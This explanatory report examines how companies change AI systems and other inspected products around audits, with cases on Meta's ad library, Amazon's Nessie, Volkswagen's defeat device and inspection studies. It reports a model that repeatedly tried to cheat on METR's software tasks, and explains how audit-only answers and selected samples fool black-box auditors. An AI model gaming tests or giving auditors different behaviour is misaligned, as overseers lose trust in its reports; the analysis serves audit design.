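# How companies change AI systems before and during audits, and what that does to the results

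## What an audit measures, and how a company can change it

An audit of an AI system is a structured test of the system against a stated standard, carried out by someone other than the team that built it. The system might screen job applicants, set the price of a loan, moderate posts or answer questions as a chatbot. The standard might come from a law, an industry body or the company's own claims. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that the test must serve accountability, so that its results can lead to consequences. They found that regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups, academics and consultancies all audit AI systems.

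An audit tests one version of an AI system over a limited period. Companies revise their systems constantly, sometimes shortly before or during an audit, and some revisions reach only the auditor. An accurate result for the tested version can therefore be a poor guide to how the system behaves for users. The size of the discrepancy depends on what the company changed, who received the change and how long it lasted.

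### Who commissions an audit

Researchers disagree on what makes an auditor "external" or "internal". In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call an auditor "external" if the company hires it and "third-party" if the company does not, as with a regulator or a newspaper. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if it has any contract with the company, while *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses that word only for the company's own audit team. A hired consultancy is therefore internal under Birhane and colleagues' definition and external under the other two. In everyday use, an external audit is a test by people from outside the company, whoever pays them.

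Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, think that what an audit is called matters less than the terms on which it is done. If the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and decides what the auditor may look at, the audit may be hard to distinguish from self-assessment. They give the example of HireVue, which sells automated job interviews and commissioned an audit of its own product. The auditor reviewed the documentation for only one candidate assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

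Upstart, a US platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, was audited after two advocacy groups objected in 2020 to its use of applicants' educational history. The groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, agreed with the company to appoint a law firm, Relman Colfax, as independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*. The monitor had the company's data and published its methods, so its reports show unusually clearly how an audit figure is produced.

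### From the deployed version to the published figure

The deployed version is the exact model, settings and surrounding software that serves ordinary users, and the audited version is the exact combination that answered the auditor. The two are sometimes identical, but often they are only close. Before releasing its model GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave American and British government testers what it called "a representative launch checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved state of a model), along with a second one that refused fewer requests. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. A company may also apply one product's results to another that the testers mostly did not test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the safety results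 of GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model in a setting that uses more computation on each answer.

The auditor then chooses cases, collects the answers and scores them, and the scoring can change the result considerably. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model tried to cheat so often that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the attempts. The last step is publication, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

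In lending, several steps can separate a model's score from a decision. Upstart's model produces risk scores, the platform turns them into interest rates and approvals, and the company makes further adjustments. Partner banks add their own criteria. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) therefore measured disparities at several points. To keep the banks' criteria from affecting the result, the monitor looked only at applicants who would have qualified with at least one partner bank if Upstart's model approved them. Black applicants were at a disadvantage in the raw scores, and in approvals both with and without the company's adjustments. That analysis used data from the third quarter of 2021. For the first quarter of 2022, the monitor relied on disparities that Upstart itself reported.

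### What the figure counts

Much of the research on altered audits uses one measure, the demographic parity gap: the difference between two groups in the share that receives the favourable decision. Write $h(x)=1$ if the system approves applicant $x$, and let $A$ mark the applicant's group. Then the gap is

$$d = P(h(X)=1 \mid A=1) - P(h(X)=1 \mid A=0).$$

A lender that approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other has a gap of 20 percentage points. Relman Colfax used the ratio of the two rates, here 40/60 or about 0.67, and treated any ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to investigate. Neither the gap nor the ratio establishes unlawful discrimination. Under the monitor's method, a low ratio leads to a search for a model that works equally well and has a smaller disparity.

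The error rate by group measures how often the system is wrong about members of each group. Raji and colleagues note that the US standards institute NIST tested face-recognition software for years without breaking the errors down this way. When it did, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. To compute an error rate, the auditor needs the true answers, and in lending these are missing for rejected applicants, who never get the chance to repay. The parity gap is easy to measure because it requires only the decisions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that the parity gap is also the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, since a company can approve more applicants from the disadvantaged group without becoming any better at judging them.

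Auditors usually estimate the gap on an audit set, the cases on which they obtain and score the system's answers. Often they have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model, its code or its training data. Cen and Alur regard this as the minimum an auditor should have. It protects trade secrets, it works on any kind of model, and in their view the evidence it produces can be traced definitively to the system, which they do not think is true of other kinds of access. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), however, worry in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that the company can return an answer its model never gave. These views conflict less than they appear to, because a black-box answer certainly came from the company's service, but black-box access alone cannot show whether the deployed version would have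 given a user the same answer. The company's documentation is little help either, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) disregards it entirely because the auditor cannot verify it.

### Five kinds of change

A lasting repair is a change a company makes because of an audit and leaves in place for all users. If the auditor measures after the repair, the result describes the system users get, as long as the rest of it stays unchanged. Such repairs are legitimate, and *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) counts better products among the purposes of auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites government tests in Britain and the United States that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of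 its monitor's recommendations but refused a central one, on how to decide whether a fairer model performs well enough to replace the existing model.

If a company fixes a system after an audit has measured it, the published result is out of date, usually to the company's disadvantage. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked, so its finding applies to the old safeguards.

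A company can make a temporary change to the system for all users around the time of an audit and reverse it afterwards. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues imagine a social media company that uses a more lenient moderation model during the audit, then returns to a stricter, possibly biased one. The audit result is then accurate only for the audit period. Users benefit from the change while it lasts. Whether the company benefits depends on how the cost of a permanent fix compares with the likelihood and consequences of being caught.

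An audit-only change never reaches users. The company recognises the auditor's queries and answers them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the emissions test. The audit result therefore describes a system that users don't get, even on the day of the test. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call the users' model $h_p$ and the auditor's model $h_m$, and they define a company as honest if the two are the same. Researchers call an audit-only change fairwashing when its purpose is to make an unfair system look fair to an outside examiner.

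A company can also leave its system alone and choose what the auditor scores. It may submit the best-scoring of several versions, or it may supply the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies a company that picks the sample for a fairness audit so that statistical tests cannot tell it from the full data. Even crude selection can make the measured gap much smaller. If the lender with the 20-point gap draws a random sample of 200 applicants from each group, chance alone moves the measured gap by about 5 points either way. If it draws ten such samples and submits the one with the smallest gap, the auditor will on average measure a gap of about 12 or 13 points, although the applicants and decisions are real and users still face a 20-point gap. Choosing among versions is less clear-cut, because the company may deploy the best-scoring one, and some of its advantage may be real.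 If the company deploys another version, the result describes a product that users do not have.

The most ordinary of the five is the routine update, in which a company retrains a model, changes a setting or swaps a component while the product keeps its name. The resulting shift in behaviour is usually called version drift. If nobody discloses the update, readers go on applying the old result to the new system, which may be better or worse. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they want each certificate to name the model version and safety configuration it is based on. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished analysing the previous one. The monitor had already found what would probably have been a workable alternative with smaller disparities for Black applicants, but saw no point in recommending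 a replacement for a model no longer in use. The update was not secret, because a programme run by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, required Upstart to give notice of significant model changes before making them. By contrast, Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm under study changed without warning.

A company can do any of this without planning to deceive anyone. Godinot and colleagues write that companies may manipulate an audit "intentionally or inadvertently", and an engineer who ships a scheduled update the week after a test may not know the test took place. The audit misleads its readers just as much either way. Intent matters for blame and penalties, but it is much harder to establish than the change itself.

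### A lender's audit month

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month from each of two groups. It approves 600 from the first group and 400 from the second, a gap of 20 percentage points. In the month of the audit it approves 550 from the second group, so the gap falls to 5, and the auditor publishes 5. The next month the lender is back to 400. Over a year with equal monthly volumes the average gap is

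$$\frac{1 \times 5 + 11 \times 20}{12} = 18.75 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Relman Colfax's ratio is 0.92 for the audit month, above the 0.90 threshold, and 0.69 for the full year. The average gap would change a little if the number of applicants varied by month. If three times as many people applied in the audit month as in any other, the gap across the year's applicants would be about 16.8 points, still more than three times the published figure.

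The published figure of 5 means something quite different if the lender keeps the new approval policy than if it never changed its policy and altered only the answers it sent to the auditor.

| What the lender did | Published gap | Gap in the audit month | Average gap over 12 months from the audit | Extra approvals in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary change | 5 | 5 | 18.75 | 150 |
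| Lasting repair | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1,800 |
| Audit-only change | 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The audit-only change also takes the least work. Suppose the auditor sends 400 cases, 200 from each group. Changing one answer from refusal to approval raises the second group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so 30 changed answers reduce the measured gap from 20 points to 5. According to a general rule from Godinot and colleagues, the number of answers the company must change is at least the gap it wants to hide, as a fraction, multiplied by the size of the smaller group.

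The temporary pattern can also arise without any intent to influence the audit. Relman Colfax notes that approval disparities at Upstart vary with adjustments for the economic cycle, the cut-offs that lending partners set and the mix of people who apply. A lender might loosen its cut-offs in March because borrowing is cheap and tighten them in April because rates have risen, and the audit might happen to fall in March. Even then, 5 would be the wrong number for the year, and the applicants refused in April would be no better off because the timing was accidental.

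An auditor who has only the figure 5 cannot tell which row of the table applies. The auditor could distinguish the repair from the temporary change by measuring again some months later. If the lender recognised the auditor again, the second measurement would not reveal the audit-only change, and the auditor would need to know what the lender told ordinary applicants.

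## Company documents and legal filings: changes made while regulators were looking

Readers can seldom tell from a published audit figure what the company changed to produce it. The company's staff usually know, and sometimes they write it down. Three cases have become public in unusual detail, though the evidence is much stronger in some than in others. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to rigging its cars for emissions tests. Meta disputes the meaning of its internal documents about scam ads in Japan. Amazon denies allegations about its pricing algorithm, and no court has yet tried them.

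The cases are comparable because each company allegedly knew where or when outsiders would look and adjusted its behaviour, but only Volkswagen's product faced a formal test against a stated standard. Japanese officials searched a public database, and the scrutiny Amazon allegedly avoided came mostly from shoppers and the press.

### Meta's Ad Library in Japan

In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about the many scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake investment schemes and celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. In December 2025 Reuters described Meta's response, based on four years of internal documents from the company's finance, legal, public policy and safety staff.

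Verification was expensive mainly because Meta would lose customers. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion. Staff said that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of total revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta could have introduced the checks in any country in less than six weeks, but it chose what staff called a "reactive only" stance, under which it would verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

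Japanese officials were using Meta's Ad Library to judge the problem of scam ads. The library is a public database, launched in 2018, where anyone can search the ads on Meta's platforms by keyword. The officials typed in words and looked at the ads that came back, which was in effect an informal black-box audit. Meta's staff noticed, and one document called the searches a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams.

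Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads in the ad library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the campaign. A legislator from the ruling party told the local press that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta's staff recorded the remark. Japan did not require advertiser verification. Nobody has shown that the cleaner search results influenced that decision, and Japan's communications ministry declined to comment.

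Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters it was "disingenuous" to call the removals misleading. He said that the company deletes the ads from its systems altogether, and that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform. He also said user reports of scams had fallen 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions were real. An ad removed from Facebook can no longer cheat anyone there, so the change affected users as well as the audit. His inference about the rest of the platform is weaker. Search results are a fair guide to the platform only if Meta removes the ads they return at about the same rate as other scam ads, and staff were targeting the ads they return. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the officials' searches return 500 of them. Deleting any 500 scam ads leaves the platform with 5% fewer. If Meta picks the 500 at random, the officials still find about 475, but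 if it picks the ones their searches return, they find none.

How closely the real campaign resembled this example depends on what share of all scam ads in Japan the chosen searches turned up, which Reuters did not report. The share may have been large, because scammers use famous names to attract victims and officials search for the same names. In that case, the campaign would have removed much of the fraud. But staff described their aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making them "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Most users never search the ad library. They see the ads Meta's algorithms show them, and an ad can reach many people without containing a word an official would search for.

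The fall in user reports is better evidence, because users report what they see. But the figure reflects all of Meta's work against scams, so it doesn't show how much the Japanese campaign contributed. Meta probably also had to keep cleaning the results, since a scammer whose account it closes can open another with a new name and birthdate. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

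Meta added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook", which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled a long list of keywords for each country to imitate the searches regulators might run. Under the playbook, staff were also to offer a regulator voluntary verification a year before any expected law, extend it to "new and risky" advertisers after six months, and ask for more time if the law came anyway.

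Staff also changed the library itself. Searches now show only active ads by default, which leaves out scams that Meta has already blocked. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what is running today, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know how many scams have run. Each new search also makes Meta's systems recheck the ads it returns and remove any violators they missed the first time, which changes what the next person will find. If an official searches for "guaranteed profit", the ads that match the phrase get an extra check that ads nobody looks up don't get.

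Taiwan got a different response because it threatened a much larger penalty. In 2024, regulators there told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply before the deadline. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls, including 96% for investment scams, but over a longer period in which the ministry also introduced its own AI system to scan ads.

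Part of the harm moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its algorithms showed the same ads more often to users in other countries, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. An audit confined to Taiwan would have correctly measured the improvement for Taiwanese users but missed the added harm to users elsewhere.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Meta's staff concentrated on the places where regulators looked, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of paying attention to the timing of outside scrutiny. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023 over what they call illegal monopolies in online retail. One claim concerns a pricing algorithm code-named Project Nessie.

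According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon's ordinary pricing software copies the lowest price it finds at other online stores, whether that price rises or falls. In the early 2010s, Amazon tested raising prices itself and found that competitors often followed. Amazon designed its Nessie software to exploit this. Nessie predicted how likely the store with the lowest price for a product was to match an increase. When a match was likely, Amazon raised its price and kept it there if the other store followed. Amazon risked being more expensive until then, but considered this worthwhile if other stores followed at least 20% of the time. Amazon also limited and rotated the affected products, which the FTC interprets as a way to avoid a backlash from shoppers.

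The FTC alleges that Nessie earned Amazon $363 million in extra profit in 2015. For later years, it cites Amazon's own estimates of $334 million in 2018 and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018 alone, customers spent almost $194 million on more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie.

Amazon typically ran Nessie around the clock, but the FTC alleges that it turned the algorithm on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. Amazon paused Nessie for the winter holidays and for Prime Day, its annual sale, because of "increased media focus and customer traffic". In January 2017, after one holiday pause, it allegedly ran Nessie on twice as many products as before to recover the lost profit. The FTC attributes the final pause, in 2019, to regulatory scrutiny, including its own investigation. It also alleges that Amazon considered reviving Nessie several times. In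 January 2022, Doug Herrington, head of Amazon's stores business, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie".

If the FTC is right, the catch-up in January reduced what shoppers saved from the pause. Suppose Nessie raises prices on 1,000 products in an ordinary month, on none in December and on 2,000 in January. The average for the two months is 1,000, the same as if Amazon had never paused. Shoppers would still come out somewhat ahead, because they buy more in December than in January. But someone who checked prices in only one of the two months would find either no increases from the algorithm (in December) or twice the usual number (in January).

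The seasonal pauses are weaker evidence of evasion than the 2019 pause, which is the only one that the FTC ties to regulators. Amazon said it made the seasonal pauses because of media attention and customer traffic, and a retailer may have ordinary commercial reasons to avoid charging more than its rivals in the busiest weeks of the year. Two pauses a year would also bring the total to eight within four years, so the count alone does not suggest that Amazon was reacting to particular investigations.

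Amazon gives a different account of what Nessie was for and why it ended. Its spokesman Tim Doyle, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, said the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. He said Amazon used it to keep its price matching from lowering some prices to unsustainable levels. He added that the tool covered only some products and that Amazon dropped it after a few years because it hadn't worked as intended.

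This is hard to reconcile with the internal material the FTC cites. The FTC alleges that Nessie raised prices on products that were already profitable, and that Amazon considered it "an incredible success". An estimated $334 million in one year is a lot for a failed project, and Herrington's question suggests that in 2022 at least one senior executive thought Amazon could still use Nessie. But the FTC picked these passages to support its case, Amazon has not yet had the chance to answer them at trial, and Nessie could have been profitable without doing what its designers wanted.

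Amazon asked the court to dismiss the Nessie claim, arguing, among other things, that a company may set its own prices even if rivals choose to follow, and that the claim came too late. The FTC can seek an injunction only against a company that is breaking the law or is about to, and Amazon had already stopped using Nessie. According to JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC’s Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains*, Amazon also complained that the FTC was attacking it for matching its rivals' lowest prices both too often and not often enough.

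Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let the claim go ahead in his *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). The alleged switching counted against Amazon because a company that has repeatedly turned an algorithm back on could do so again. He also held that the FTC had adequately alleged an anticompetitive purpose. Both conclusions assume the allegations are true, as a judge must at that stage, so neither is a finding of fact. Doyle made the same point to Fortune (2024) and said the allegations are not true.

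The case is due to go to trial without a jury on March 29, 2027. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that the two sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, and that their replies are due on December 23. The trial may still be delayed. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree over whether to keep the March date after a California judge called the planned January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic. The FTC and the states now say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, but that figure covers its rules for marketplace sellers, not Nessie.

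### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the established case of a product that detected when it was being tested. The company admitted the central facts, including how the scheme began, when it pleaded guilty in a US court in 2017. In 2006, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where strict new limits were about to apply to nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. The engineers concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so they designed software that made the car meet them only during the test.

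Regulators test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds and has no reason to steer. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If the readings matched a test, the emissions controls worked fully. Otherwise the software switched to settings that weakened them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

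Volkswagen put the same software in the cars that regulators tested and the cars that customers drove, so an inspector who compared version numbers would have found nothing wrong. The software chose different settings during tests than on the road. That switch in settings was an audit-only change, even though every customer's car contained the software that made it.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to know how much diesel cars sold in the United States polluted on real roads, and expected them to be cleaner than European ones. It commissioned a team at West Virginia University, which drove three cars in California in 2013 with portable instruments that measured their exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen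 Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on rural uphill roads.

The two Volkswagens passed when the team tested them on a dynamometer at the California regulator's laboratory, so their emissions controls evidently could work and a simple breakdown was unlikely. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the instruments or the Californian roads explained the Volkswagens' road results. The remaining explanation was that something differed between the laboratory and the road and affected the Volkswagens far more than the BMW.

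The road measurements revealed a discrepancy in the cars' emissions but could not establish its cause. After the team published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were responsible. In December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but the California regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015, sixteen months after the road results appeared, that it had installed software to defeat the test. It did so only after it became clear that the EPA and California would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without a convincing explanation.

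Volkswagen also refined the software after some customers' cars began to suffer hardware failures in about 2012. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. The company made the software better at recognising a test by using the angle of the steering wheel. It then installed the new function in cars already on the road through an update that it presented to customers and regulators as an improvement.

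Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned in September 2015 and said he was not aware of any wrongdoing on his part. In the United States, the company agreed in 2016 to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. In 2017 it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

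### What records can and cannot establish

Internal records are most useful for showing why and how a company made a change, which is hard to infer from measurements. A Japanese official who found no scam ads could not have known whether Meta had solved the problem or had just learned which terms officials searched for. The documents show which of these Meta was trying to do, what the alternative would have cost and how staff carried out the work. They are less reliable on effects, because staff have reasons to exaggerate their success when they report to managers. Nothing in the reported documents establishes how many scam ads Japanese users went on seeing.

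The surviving records are also incomplete. Volkswagen admitted that employees had deleted documents as the investigation progressed. The FTC has accused Amazon executives of hiding evidence about the company's pricing rules by using Signal, a messaging app that can delete chats automatically. Amazon called the accusation "reckless" in February 2026, according to Law360's *US Coverage*. Someone with a purpose has usually selected what does become public, such as an employee who leaks documents or a lawyer who chooses quotations for a complaint.

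These three cases do not show how common the practice is. Reuters needed access to Meta's internal documents, the FTC had legal powers to demand Amazon's, and the West Virginia team came across Volkswagen's software by accident. Three exposed cases would imply about six in total if half of all such schemes came to light, and about 300 if one in a hundred did. The records cannot help choose between these figures because they do not cover companies that nobody investigated or companies that changed nothing under scrutiny. They are also likely to miss smaller changes. Volkswagen's scheme took years of engineering and left a lot of evidence, but an engineer who loosens one threshold for the week of an audit may never write it down.

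## Experiments in other inspected industries

Economists and health researchers have studied industries with long records of routine inspection to learn how organisations usually behave when inspected. These records let them compare the behaviour of large numbers of organisations, most never accused of wrongdoing, during measurement and at other times, rather than rely on a few exposed cases.

### When everyone knows the date

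The US government limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air and uses local monitors to judge whether each county complies. Factories in a county that exceeds the limit face stricter permits, and the area can lose federal highway money. For years many monitors sampled the air only every sixth day, because a technician had to collect each filter by hand. The EPA published each year's sampling dates in advance.

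Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 sites on monitored and unmonitored days. The sites were monitored every sixth day. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. A six-day cycle matches neither the week nor the seasons, so monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week. The two sets of days should therefore have been equally polluted if nobody was reacting to the monitoring schedule.

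Zou then looked at places where polluters had no reason to react to the monitoring schedule. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured toxic pollutants on much the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites where a monitor shut down permanently, the gap disappeared afterwards because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been running and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back for the monitor rather than just moving dirty work to other days.

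The average of 1.6% includes many counties that had nothing to worry about. When a county's reading for the previous month was above the annual limit, then 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the gap exceeded 7%. Where the air was far below the limit, Zou found no gap. If $s$ is the share of days that the monitor runs and $g$ is the gap, the monitor understates the true average by about

$$(1-s)\,g.$$

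With sampling every sixth day, a gap of 1.6% hides about 1.3% of the pollution, which would rarely matter, but a gap of 7% hides about 5.8%. A county that recorded a comfortable 14.2 would then be just above 15, if the gap lasted all year and ground-level pollution followed the satellite readings.

The study's main weakness is that it can't identify who cut back. The satellite takes its measurements at about 10:30 in the morning, over squares of 10 by 10 kilometres that are too large to pick out a single factory. Zou did find that local governments were 10% more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitored days. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy, but the monitoring schedule accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers.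 Those plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can shift production from one day to another more easily than a power plant that runs around the clock.

*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, repeated Zou's analysis with newer data, from 2014 to 2020, and got less clear results. For monitors that ran every third day, it found 9% more pollution on days they were not scheduled to run, whereas Zou had found no significant gap at such sites on average. Its result for the six-day monitors, the basis of Zou's main finding, was inconclusive. It also found a 4% gap at daily monitors, which have no scheduled days off. These estimates are weak because the analysis did not adjust for season or weather and did not exclude wildfires.

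The follow-up's site-by-site comparison is more informative. Of 423 sites monitored intermittently, 151 had significantly dirtier air when the monitor was off and only 17 had significantly cleaner air. Among 609 sites monitored daily, the corresponding numbers were 22 and 24, showing no tendency either way. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the watchdog's findings, but did not share those analyses. Industry representatives had told the agency that planning production around the monitors would not be economical. The follow-up supports Zou's general concern but doesn't replicate the original estimate.

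Banks also know which date to prepare for. International regulators use year-end figures to score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do to the global financial system. A bank must hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, if its score passes a fixed threshold, and more again at each higher threshold.

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) studied 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. It compared banks close to a threshold, which had the most to gain from a slightly lower score, with banks further away, before and after the rules took effect in 2016. The two groups behaved similarly before then. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives contracts at year-end by significantly more than the others. The paper attributes about €30 trillion of the year-end drop to the rules, which is about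 half of the total drop and 5% of the global market. The €30 trillion is the face value of the contracts, which is far more than the money at risk.

Trading slows in many markets around Christmas, but that should affect both groups of banks, so comparing them largely removes the effect. The banks were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the estimate depends on the assumption that both would have kept behaving alike without the rules. The evidence was also less robust for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds.

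The evidence from the repo market is clearer. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, estimates that before each quarter-end, banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion, about a tenth of the total, from one part of the American repo market. Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, used records of individual euro transactions and also linked the drop to banks' incentive to look better on the reporting date.

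These short dips can change regulators' decisions. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that year-end reductions lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of those banks avoided being classified as globally important.

Measuring more often is the obvious remedy, and there is some evidence from banks that it works. European banks could calculate one safety ratio from their position on the last day of the quarter, while banks in some other countries had to average their daily positions. Research that Naylor and colleagues cite found that the European banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end significantly more than the others. In air monitoring, more frequent measurement no longer has to cost more. The EPA Office of Inspector General puts the annual cost of an automatic, continuous monitor at about $22,000, compared with $41,000 for a filter-based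 one.

The other option is to keep the dates secret. The EPA stopped posting its monitoring calendar in December 2024 and now gives it only to those who need it. Zou had doubted that the dates would stay secret, because local governments need the schedule to run the monitors and also have a stake in good results.

### Surprise visits

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Each inspection lasts about a week, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used records from 1,984 hospitals of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

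Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues found a drop of 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. To check whether the drop could be due to chance, they shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes this produced. At major teaching hospitals, the drop was 0.38 points.

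A surprise inspection stops a hospital from preparing in the weeks just before it, but everyone knows once the inspectors are in the building. AcademyHealth notes that hospitals now often train their staff in "survey readiness". The resulting change was temporary and reached every patient, including those no inspector saw.

The study's main weakness is that nobody knows what the staff did differently. The effect is small, and a known mechanism would have made it easier to trust. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article for Harvard Medical School, reports no difference in hospital infections or in most of the other things that inspectors look at. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more alert. If the effect is real, it is also a problem for inspectors, because the measures they usually check would not have shown that the week was unusual. *Patient mortality drops during inspections*,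 in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Joint Commission responded by asking hospitals to find out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year.

Unlike the study by Barnett and colleagues, a randomised trial in Denmark compared unannounced inspections with announced ones. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones, and found no difference in how well the two groups met the standards. A trial with 23 hospitals can easily miss a modest effect, but the result counts against the idea that surprise inspections always uncover much more.

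By contrast, *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* reports different grades for announced and unannounced inspections of Finnish food factories, and recommends more unannounced ones "to capture the true situation in the establishment". The researchers could not test the difference statistically. Inspectors may also have chosen unannounced visits for factories they already suspected, which would produce a difference even if advance notice had no effect.

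One plausible explanation for the mixed results is that notice helps only with problems an organisation can fix in time. A food factory can clean its floors in two days, but a hospital can't replace its record system that quickly. After a trial in 2017, Australia nevertheless made short-notice assessments (for example, with 48 hours' warning) compulsory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*.

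### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

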